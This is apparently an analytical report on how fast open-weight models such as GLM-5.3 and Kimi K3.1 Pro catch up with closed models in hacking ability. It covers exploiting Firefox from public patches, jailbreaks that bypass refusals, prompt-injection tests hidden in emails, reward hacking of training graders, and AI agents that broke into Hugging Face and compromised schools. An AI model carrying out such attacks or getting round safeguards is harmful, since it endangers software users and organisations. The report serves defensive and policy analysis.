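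Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to companies in April so that they could secure their software, and those companies had 211 days to prepare. Defenders who had to wait for a generally available model had less time.

Restricting the closed model only delayed general access to this level of ability. Martin reports that in June the US government used its export controls to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. By November, people anywhere could download a model that did as well on AISI's ranges.

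### How much ten attempts can show

K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten, but these samples are too small to show that K3.1 Pro is better. By a standard calculation, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and two successes with a rate from 3% to 56%. If Mythos 5's true success rate were 50% and K3.1 Pro's only 20%, K3.1 Pro would still do at least as well in about 11% of such comparisons.

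The average number of steps is better evidence that the two models are equal, because it includes failed attempts. The models were one step apart on Doing Life and had similar averages on the advanced version. But the two ranges share a name and probably much of their design, so together they are weaker evidence than two unrelated tests would be. Faisal reports that AISI would not rule out modest differences.

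Both models failed on the Zero Energy range, but either might succeed occasionally, since a model that could break in one time in ten would fail twelve times in a row 28% of the time. The newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved the range in AISI's tests. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range is meant to test whether a model can discover an attack route by itself. K3.1 Pro's successes on Doing Life show a lesser skill, the ability to follow a long route that someone has left open.

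### How well the forecast did

If K3.1 Pro is at least as good as Mythos Preview, the forecast for Mythos Preview was correct, with the weights arriving three days before the last date in the range. Missing by a week would have meant little, because the range came from two open-weight models and a handful of tests. It matters more that an open-weight model reached this level about four months before March 2027, the earliest date in the same-speed forecast. That favours the fixed delay, although a jump of only three months would leave almost no gap between the two forecasts.

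The forecast has passed its test only for network attacks. Epoch AI found the April jump clearest in exploit development, where Kimi K3 produced no full exploits in July. AISI's December test does not show that K3.1 Pro did better. A model can complete Doing Life without being able to break into an up-to-date browser, so the range results do not show that open-weight models have caught up in attacking browsers too.

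This is also only one successful forecast, and it depended on one company's decision to release its weights. If Moonshot had kept them private, the lag would have kept growing until another developer released an equally capable open-weight model. Epoch AI's hacking index offers some independent support, since Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. A lag of four to seven months is a sensible assumption for planning, but it is not yet regular enough to rely on to the month.

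### A steady lag and a rising level

AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held while openly available models have become better at hacking. The equation for a fixed delay implies that when closed models improve, open-weight models must improve too, in large jumps as well as small ones. A defender who tracked only the lag would miss this improvement. In June, the best open-weight model stalled a third of the way through The Last Ones, a network without defensive software. By November, the best one could sometimes take over a network protected by antivirus.

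The same arithmetic applies to the models that solved Zero Energy. Moonshot's launch comparison of 23 October already included GPT-6 Astra. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, one would match GPT-6 Astra between late February and late May 2027, or earlier, because GPT-6 Astra predates the comparison. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open-weight models to catch up during 2027 with the best closed models of December 2026.

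Ordinary programming scores are a poor guide to when that will happen. Moonshot AI reported that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. But on Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra gained access on every completed run, while K3.1 Pro never did.

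## GLM-5.3: conflicting cyber scores and a delayed release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, almost twelve weeks before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro. In Z.ai's own tests, the model scored slightly higher than the best American models on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding flaws in software. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. In October, Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models on Epoch AI's hacking index, the Cyber ECI.

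Both results can be right, because CyberGym tests an early step of an attack and the leading models now get similar scores on it. The GLM-5.3 results also provide evidence on exploits, which AISI's December test of K3.1 Pro did not cover.

### What CyberGym measures

CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, each based on a known flaw in an open-source program. The model gets the source code and a description of the flaw, and has to write an input that makes the program crash. A crash proves that the model has located the flaw and can reach it, but an attacker usually needs a working exploit as well. ExploitBench and the larger ExploitGym test whether a model can write one.

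Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives scores on all three:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, 2 hours per task (of 869) | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours per task (of 869) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 solved fewer tasks in six hours than either American model did in two.

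DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the Claude scores to Mythos 5, but Z.ai labels them "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)". Fable 5 is Anthropic's public model, and its safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model. The safeguards can't have interfered much on ExploitBench, because the score there was 78%.

Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 on CyberGym inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with one attempt per task and no time limit. Z.ai deleted the programs' version history and blocked most websites so the model could not look up the official fix. It describes these settings only for GLM-5.3, and the other developers' scores may come from different settings.

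### Why a small lead means little

GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 by 0.7 points, or about eleven tasks. The standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.845 \times 0.155}{1507}} \approx 0.9 \text{ points}$$

so a different selection of similar tasks could easily have reversed the order.

All eight models in Z.ai's comparison scored between 77.2% and 84.5%. On ExploitBench, the scores ran from 24.4% to 78.0%. As in the comparison of V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, tasks that every model solves, or that none can solve, hide the difference. Suppose a test has 1,500 tasks, of which every model solves 1,150 and none can solve 200. Only 150 tasks are left to separate them. A model that solves 50 of those scores 80%, and one that solves 100 scores 83.3%. The second model is twice as good on the tasks that matter, but it leads by only three points. (The numbers are invented.)

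Scores on most benchmarks eventually reach the top, and Epoch AI estimates that this takes one to three years. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes the same problem in established hacking tests. Irregular therefore tests models on real systems, where the models have found previously unknown flaws.

### How the Cyber ECI combines tests

The Cyber ECI uses the same curve as Epoch AI's general index: a model of capability *C* should score σ(α(*C* − *D*)) on a benchmark with difficulty *D* and slope α. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index contains almost no hacking tests, so Epoch AI adds 34 of them and fits everything together. This gives each benchmark *b* a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI then keeps those fixed, sets the other subjects aside, and looks for the capability that comes closest to a model's actual hacking scores *y*:

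$$\min_C \sum_b \left[\sigma(\alpha_b(C - D_b)) - y_b\right]^2$$

The full formula has a small extra term that makes the fit more stable. Epoch AI refits each model 2,000 times on randomly drawn benchmark results to estimate the uncertainty.

A benchmark with bunched scores has little influence on this kind of fit. A simplified version with only CyberGym and ExploitBench shows why. Let *x* be GLM-5.3's ability on a scale where GLM-5.2 is 0 and Fable 5 is 1, and replace the curves with straight lines. Fable 5 beat GLM-5.2 by 6.6 points on CyberGym and by 53.6 on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.3 beat it by 7.3 and 30.0. The best fit minimises

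$$(6.6x - 7.3)^2 + (53.6x - 30.0)^2$$

CyberGym alone would give *x* = 1.11, slightly above Fable 5. ExploitBench alone would give 0.56. Together they give 0.57, almost exactly the ExploitBench result. Setting *x* to 0.57 misses GLM-5.3's CyberGym score by less than four points, whereas setting it to 1.11 would miss its ExploitBench score by almost thirty. (This calculation is the author's. The real index uses many more tests.)

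The fit assumes that a single ability underlies all the tests. If finding flaws and exploiting them are separate skills, GLM-5.3 could match the best closed models at finding flaws but be well behind at exploiting them, and a single score would not show the difference. A company that wants to find flaws in its own code might reasonably give more weight to CyberGym.

Epoch AI also scales the index so that hacking scores rise at the same overall pace as general scores. The index therefore cannot show whether AI is improving faster at hacking than at other things. The number of months by which open models lag closed ones is still meaningful, because the scaling affects both alike and doesn't change the date when their scores match.

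### How far behind in writing exploits

Independent tests confirm that GLM-5.3 is much better at writing exploits than its predecessor. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 wrote working browser exploits in a study of Firefox, which Kimi K3 had failed to do on ExploitBench in July.

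In Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Blanco's article *GLM-5.3* (2026). The difference is well within chance. The models also scored similarly on ExploitBench, where CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2% and Z.ai measured GLM-5.3 at 54.4%. Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 nearly match those published by UK AISI and CAISI, so its settings probably did not inflate GLM-5.3's score by much.

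If GLM-5.3 is about as good as Mythos Preview at exploits, the forecast based on AISI's lag also held for this skill. The forecast range was 7 August to 7 November, and Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. In that case, companies with access to Mythos Preview since April had 143 days to prepare for an open-weight model with similar exploit skill, ten weeks less than they had before K3.1 Pro.

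This also makes Barry's figure of six to seven months less surprising. An open-weight model that matched Mythos Preview was 4.7 months behind on 28 August but more than six months behind by mid-October, although neither model had changed. The rest of the index may also include skills in which GLM-5.3 is weaker. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but it still trailed the leading models.

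### The same model, trained further

Z.ai wrote in its announcement, "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3" (quoted in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*). The company started from GLM-5.2's base model, kept the architecture, and trained the model on more practice tasks with more computing power. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2's weights in June, two months before it announced GLM-5.3. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that DeepSeek had improved V4 Flash in the same way.

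GLM-5.3's gain in hacking ability from further training can be measured, unlike Kimi K3.1 Pro's. From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, the ExploitBench score more than doubled, and the number of ExploitGym tasks solved in two hours rose from 29 to 105. The June and July tests of GLM-5.2 therefore showed much less hacking ability than the model could reach with further training.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai used AI agents to build practice tasks because it needed more than its staff could make. A separate agent checked that each task was solvable and then graded the attempts. Z.ai trusted only graders that accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. The company also had to stop the model from exploiting loopholes in the grading.

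The gains in hacking came partly from deliberate training, although Z.ai calls them "emergent". The company rewarded the model for finding flaws, and it became better at exploiting them than Z.ai had intended. Someone who set out to train a model to write exploits might get even better results.

### What further training would take

A rough estimate of the cost starts from the 40 billion parameters that GLM-5.3 uses for each token, out of 753 billion in total. Generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes about six more. Suppose an outsider runs 100,000 practice attempts of a million tokens each, or 100 billion tokens. The computation is then

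$$8 \times (40 \times 10^9) \times 10^{11} = 3.2 \times 10^{22} \text{ operations}$$

A data-centre graphics processor that sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 44,000 hours, which would cost roughly $110,000 at $2.50 an hour.

Training all the parameters also takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 12 terabytes in total. That would fill 150 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which could finish the work in about twelve days. (This is the author's estimate, and it relies on assumptions about the number of attempts, the processor speed and the hourly price.) Failed experiments, long texts and the computers that host the practice tasks could multiply the cost several times. Even at a million dollars, a state or a large company could afford it, and perhaps a rich criminal group could too.

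Skill is probably the greater obstacle. Lambert argues in Interconnects that Z.ai is exceptionally good at this kind of training, and that nobody can simply copy the practice tasks and the systems needed to run them at scale. An attacker's job would be easier in one respect, because hacking tasks are relatively simple to grade. The grader only has to check whether a program crashed, for example, or whether the model retrieved a secret file.

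There are other reasons not to assume that outsiders could have made GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2. The claim that the two models share a base model comes from Z.ai, although anyone can compare their weights. Z.ai could start from internal versions of the model and reuse its own training data, while an outsider has only the finished weights. Some of the improvement in hacking may also have come from the much broader training in programming, which would cost more to repeat than training on exploits alone.

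So far, few people seem to be training GLM-5.3 further in public. Its Hugging Face page lists 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions, but only three fine-tuned ones. A group that trained the model for attacks would be unlikely to publish the result there.

Running the model is easier than training it, but still takes at least 217 gigabytes of memory, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *GLM-5.3*. Fitting the model into that much memory means compressing it to about 2.3 bits per parameter, which usually makes a model somewhat less capable.

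### Two weeks of delay

Z.ai first offered GLM-5.3 through its paid coding service, where it could watch how people used the model. Selected security partners tested it in controlled settings while the company prepared the weights for publication. Cornelißen reports that Z.ai wanted time to strengthen the safeguards because the model had become better than planned at finding flaws. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes an AI governance researcher at Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds.

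Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. In a statement quoted in IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), the company mentions two additional weeks of safety evaluation but no specific change to the model. GLM-5.2 had the permissive MIT licence, while GLM-5.3 has its own licence, which still allows local use, further training and commercial use. Organisations must pass a security review only if they have more than $10 billion in annual revenue and want to offer the model to others as a service. This rule could make a large cloud company more careful, but it doesn't stop an attacker from using a private copy.

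Baptista and Chen report that, at launch, Z.ai said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals come with the downloaded weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed these refusals 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but outsiders can repeat the GLM-5.3 part of the test on the published weights.

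The delay was also meant to help defenders. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security companies such as Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab among Z.ai's partners. Together they found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. But security researchers usually give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, so the two-week delay was too short for many of these repairs.

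### Whether to publish such a model

Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to GLM-5.3's launch page. OpenAI sells closed models and benefits if customers or governments distrust open ones. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's own test agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

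Z.ai responded in a post, quoted in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, that an open world needs "an open shield" as well as open attack surfaces. It argued that open-source maintainers and small security teams should have strong tools, not just the organisations a closed laboratory approves. The company admitted that it could not control what people did with the weights after publication.

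The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* covers the same argument over GLM-5.2, between Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, and Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in after American models refused to help. Delangue argues that a defence which stops one attack can stop millions of others. Papadatos, whose organisation found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking tasks, calls this overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

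They are thinking of different defenders. If a browser maker fixes a flaw and the update installs automatically, one fix protects hundreds of millions of people, as Delangue expects. A hospital with old equipment may have to test each update and schedule it around patients, and it stays exposed until then, even though a fix exists. Publishing a model like GLM-5.3 therefore helps most where a few skilled people maintain software for everyone, and does the most harm where thousands of organisations have to apply the fixes themselves.

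Lambert doubts that one company's restraint matters much, since another developer would soon publish a similar model. The benefit of restraint depends on how long that takes. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out almost ten weeks after GLM-5.3's. AISI did not test whether K3.1 Pro writes exploits equally well, but if it does, Z.ai could have given defenders about ten more weeks by keeping GLM-5.3's weights private. That would have brought many of the flaws found in August close to the usual 90-day deadline.

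Blanco cites Lambert as saying that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October. The absence of a publicly known attack is evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it covers less than six weeks. Attackers who run a model on their own computers leave no records with its developer, so investigators may not learn which model they used.

### What the rules cover

The White House's voluntary 2026 framework provides for hacking-risk reviews of certain closed frontier models. The Next Web reports that it does not yet cover open-weight models. The government may therefore review a closed model that only approved customers can use, while anyone can download an open-weight model of similar skill that has had no such review. In August, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models.

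China's rules apply to Z.ai, but Graham Webster of Stanford said in The Next Web that they focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology. Xi Jinping has supported open weights while insisting on human control of AI. Z.ai presented the two-week delay as its own safety decision.

The European Union's AI Act applies to open-weight models. It exempts freely licensed models from some paperwork unless they pose "systemic risk". Developers of models that do must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can enforce these duties from August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. At six operations per active parameter per token, a model of GLM-5.3's design would exceed that threshold after about 42 trillion tokens, so whether the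 presumption applies depends on how much text Z.ai used. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it can order a dangerous model withdrawn from the European market. After 28 August, such an order could have stopped companies from offering GLM-5.3 in Europe, but copies already downloaded would still have worked.

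## Firefox: what a head start gives defenders

Mozilla had the head start that a preparation window is supposed to provide. In spring 2026, it searched Firefox's code with Claude Mythos Preview, when no open-weight model was known to be as good at hacking. In October, two months after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Epoch AI tested how well that model could attack Firefox. Mozilla had removed hundreds of old flaws by then, but GLM-5.3 still broke into every version Epoch AI tried, using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped.

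### From 22 flaws to 271

The work started with Claude Opus 4.6, a model that anyone could pay to use. Early in 2026, it found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox within two weeks, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025. Opus 4.6 was much worse at exploiting the flaws. According to MEXC, it produced two exploits in several hundred attempts, at a cost of about $4,000, and they worked only in a test setup without the browser's usual protections.

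Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to "a limited group of critical industry partners", as quoted in Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026), through a programme named Project Glasswing. *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched* reports that about 50 partners had used the model by late May, and Fasano and colleagues report that these partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Mozilla got an early version through its existing work with Anthropic. Firefox 150, released in the week of 21 April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla had found with it.

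Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* breaks the 271 down by severity:

| Rating | What it means | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| High | normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw | 180 |
| Moderate | as serious as high, but the victim has to take unusual and complex steps | 80 |
| Low | annoying, but far from harming the user | 11 |

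Mozilla bases a high rating on how the program crashes and generally doesn't build an exploit to check whether an attacker could use the flaw. Firefox also has several layers of protection, so an attacker usually needs to combine flaws in different layers to take over the browser. The 180 flaws are therefore possible parts of an attack, and nobody knows how many would have been useful in a real one.

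The jump from 22 to 271 also exaggerates the difference between the two models, because Mozilla built its own search system in between. The system points a model at one file, lets it write and run tests, and discards suspected flaws that it cannot reproduce. It had already found many flaws with Opus 4.6. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. By Mozilla's breakdown, roughly 115 of these came from outside reports, other models or older techniques. Those alone are four or five times the usual monthly total, so April would have been exceptional even without Mythos Preview.

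Fixing the flaws took more people than finding them. Over 100 people contributed code, and others sorted the reports, tested the fixes and managed the releases. AI helps less with this part of the work. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested fixes that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for six serious vulnerabilities. The fixes seldom closed every route to the flaw without changing how the program behaved. A volunteer project might need most of a year to work through a list of 271 flaws.

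According to TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026), Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, wrote in April, "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." Two weeks later, Mozilla said it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden flaws, some of which were 15 or 20 years old.

### How a fix gives the flaw away

Firefox is open source, and Mozilla publishes changes to the code before it ships the version containing them. Mozilla describes security fixes as ordinary improvements, but anyone can compare the old code with the new and try to work out what was wrong while users are still running the old version. Security researchers call the time between when a fix becomes public and when users install it the patch gap.

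*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 fixes in Firefox 148 and 149 and found a median of 19 days between a fix becoming public and the release containing it. Firefox downloads the update automatically but installs it only when the user restarts the browser, so someone who leaves it open for a week goes another week without the fix.

Nineteen days used to be fairly safe, because few people had the skill to work backwards from a fix to the flaw. The WannaCry ransomware struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used. A 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant found that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 such flaws.

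Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested how much AI shortens this. They gave each model one of the 18 fixes and the part of Firefox that runs websites' code, separated from the rest of the browser. Mythos Preview built exploits for eight of the flaws, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 built two, and Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 built one each, all with their safeguards switched off.

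Restricting Mythos Preview therefore made it safer to publish fixes, as well as giving defenders time to search for vulnerabilities. In April, few attackers had a model that could turn a published fix into an exploit before the patched version was released, so publishing was less dangerous than it would be in October. Mozilla published and released hundreds of fixes during this safer period.

### Six versions, six exploits

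In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, an October study for Epoch AI, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 a harder task. It had to attack the complete browser without being told which code changes were security fixes. The goal was to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking anything. Such an attack could steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in.

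The setup imitated an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. According to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026), GLM-5.3 received the Firefox version, a few simple tools and the information public on the day of release. Its first instruction was to look for fixes that had not reached the current version. It then worked without help for up to 48 hours.

It succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October, from 156.0 to 158.0.1. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 at hosting companies' prices for the model. Neither Z.ai nor any other provider stopped the work. Epoch AI had described the work as a security exercise, but otherwise it looked the same as a real attack.

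Even if the six versions were independent tests, success on all six would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%. They are not independent, since 156.0.1 is a small update to 156.0, and the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on the same additional flaw. Ament and colleagues also count successes by version rather than by attempt. In their summary, they mention approaches that GLM-5.3 tried and abandoned, but not how many complete attempts it made or how many of those failed.

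The price of $1,000 applies once the setup works. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox tests, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. An attacker could skip the offline environment but would probably have to pay for some failed experiments. Firefox releases a new version about once a week, so having an exploit ready for each one would then cost around $50,000 a year, if they all stayed as easy to attack as these six.

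In the most recent versions of Firefox, GLM-5.3 could use the public fixes to gain only limited control over the browser. To get at the file, it also needed an unpublished vulnerability, which Cornelißen reports it found by itself in every attempt. Epoch AI told Mozilla about the vulnerability, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks harder.

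Mozilla's head start began in February, when it started searching Firefox with leading closed models, so either those searches missed this flaw or a later code change introduced it. One flaw is weak evidence of how many remain, but GLM-5.3 did not need many flaws.

Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed, although Epoch AI spent about as much on them. Ament and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed, but it is a reason not to assume that every browser can be attacked for $1,000. The study also covers only the exploit, and a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page and avoid detection. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

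### Months of lag, days of exposure

The lag and the patch gap are on very different scales:

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's announcement (7 April) to GLM-5.3's weights (28 August) | 143 days |
| Mythos Preview's announcement to Firefox 150 | about 14 days |
| Public fix to Firefox release, early 2026 | 19 days (median) |
| Public fix to Firefox release, if it ships in the next weekly update | up to 7 days |
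| Time GLM-5.3 needed for an exploit | 12 to 48 hours |

Suppose Mozilla found an old flaw on 7 April, needed a month to fix it, and shipped the fix 19 days after publishing it. Users would have had the update on 26 May, three months before anyone could download GLM-5.3. The head start would have been long enough for this flaw even if Mozilla had worked at half the speed.

A longer lag would not help with a flaw that Mozilla found in the autumn, because the open-weight model was already available. If Mozilla published the fix on 1 October and shipped it on 8 October, an attacker with GLM-5.3 could have had an exploit between half a day and two days after publication. Every Firefox user would then have been exposed for at least five days. With the earlier wait of 19 days between publishing and shipping, they would have been exposed for at least 17.

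The number of fixes matters as well as the delay. Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports that since February Mozilla has shipped more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025. On average, the number of fixes that are public but not yet shipped is

$$\text{exposed fixes} = \text{fixes per day} \times \text{days until release}$$

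If Mozilla makes 25 fixes a month and each waits 19 days to ship, about 16 are exposed at any time. With seven times as many fixes and a wait of seven days, about 41 are exposed. To bring that back to 16, Mozilla would have to ship each fix in less than three days. This calculation is the author's and assumes that the wait in 2025 was also 19 days. Most of the exposed fixes would not help an attacker, but an attacker needs only one or two useful ones.

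So a successful search for flaws makes the patch gap more dangerous for a while. Leaving the flaws unfixed would be worse, because GLM-5.3 can also find some of them without studying a fix.

Antipov writes that Mozilla has seen signs that GLM-5.3 can use some fixes to exploit flaws that stronger models found. Mozilla has halved the time between major versions, moved to weekly updates, and again keeps a fix's tests private until users have the update. It also plans to stagger its fixes so that flaws in two layers of protection are never exposed at the same time. An attacker who learned of one flaw from its fix would then have to find the other without such help.

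GLM-5.3 did that in Epoch AI's study. Staggering will therefore work only if unpublished flaws become hard to find, which depends on Mozilla continuing its search. Mozilla has set no date for the change and doesn't want it to slow down repairs. Testing a browser update takes several days, which limits how fast Mozilla can release repairs and is already longer than GLM-5.3 needs.

### Which software gains

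Xiao and colleagues chose Firefox partly because it is close to the best case for defenders. It has paid staff and updates itself in the background. Other software takes longer to repair:

| Software | How long a fix takes to reach users |
|---|---|
| Windows computers on Microsoft's Autopatch service | 7 days to reach 90% of them, with a forced restart on day 11 |
| Business software | typically many weeks or months |
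| Router firmware and phone operating systems | often weeks or months |
| Industrial and medical devices | until the next maintenance period, or until the manufacturer allows an update |

Testing and downtime account for much of companies' delay in installing patches, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). A head start of 143 days leaves room for a delay of several weeks if the software's maker had access to the restricted model and used it early, but the same delay is far too long once attackers have a comparable model.

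Some attackers already move that fast. According to Digital Today, Google's *M-Trends 2026* report describes attacks on two software tools that began 20 hours and less than ten hours after the flaws became public. Those cases don't show that the attackers used AI. But *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign at the end of August in which AI agents running on an open-weight model exploited two flaws in a print server four days after their disclosure. The agents compromised 395 organisations, half of them schools.

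Keeping source code secret offers some protection, but less than it used to. Mythos Preview also built eight exploits from Windows fixes, at about $2,000 each, even though Microsoft doesn't publish the source code. Epoch AI hasn't tested whether open-weight models can do this, but Ament and colleagues expect the threat to grow.

Someone else's head start may even make embedded devices less safe. Many contain copies of open-source components that the device manufacturers update late or never. When the maintainers of such a component use a restricted model to find a flaw and then publish the fix, users of the current version become safer, but attackers can use the fix to find the same flaw in every device with an old copy. Waiting to publish the fix wouldn't avoid this, because some of those devices will never get the update.

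Abandoned software has no one to write a fix. People still running it could use a months-long preparation window to replace it or disconnect it from the internet, but only if they know they are running it.

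## Safeguards and biological misuse: tests of Kimi K2.5, gpt-oss and GLM-5.2

GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox for Epoch AI even though Z.ai had trained it to refuse malicious tasks. Refusal tests mainly measure how an open-weight model responds before anyone modifies it. Since anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals and run the model without filters, its capability score is a better guide to misuse than its refusal rate.

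In biology, however, a capability score can overstate the danger, because a model can only give advice on virology. A person still has to do the laboratory work, whereas a hacking agent carries out the attack itself.

### What GLM-5.2 refused

For its July assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. Topics included sabotage, attack planning and getting past common defences. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests. CAISI then repeated them using whichever of 30 publicly known jailbreaks worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most of them, and the jailbreak tended to reduce the relevant detail in its responses.

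The result was very different when the task was to build an exploit, with no mention of a victim. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, each of which could run to 300 turns. Ten tasks is a small sample, and a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still refuse none of ten about 6% of the time. But according to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks (those with both peaceful and harmful applications) set by the safety organisation SaferAI. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

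SaferAI and CAISI probably tested different things, which would explain why SaferAI's result seems to contradict CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refuses malicious requests. GLM-5.2 seems to refuse when a request states a bad purpose, and an attacker has no reason to state one. A stricter rule would also hinder security staff, who write exploits too. American models had already refused to help Hugging Face investigate its break-in.

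CAISI also tested the models on a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered far more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models in the comparison, which included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 is the successor to Kimi K2.5, so its results are only indirect evidence about K2.5. The test scored whether a model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answer was correct, so wrong instructions could score as high as correct ones.

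CAISI tested the American models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, as the public gets them, with their developers' filters on. It ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights without extra filters, as someone with a private copy would. Z.ai's own service might block more requests. The results therefore show the safeguards a user would encounter in each case, but not which company better trained its model to refuse.

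Moonshot's models seem no stricter than Z.ai's. Forkast reports that in the official British and American test, Kimi K3 helped with exploit development and attacks "without pushback". Forkast infers that K3's safety layer failed to detect the intent behind the prompts, but Moonshot may equally well have decided not to train K3 to refuse such work.

CAISI found GLM-5.2 stronger on a safeguard that protects the user. An agent that reads someone's email can encounter hidden instructions from an attacker, for example to forward private files. CAISI planted such instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, using the best of 31 published attacks for each model, and GLM-5.2 never followed them. It held out longer than the other open-weight models against attacks that an automated system kept improving, but not as long as the American closed ones. This kind of safeguard is more likely to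 stay in place after a model is downloaded, because the person running the model wants to keep it.

### Why the results are a lower bound

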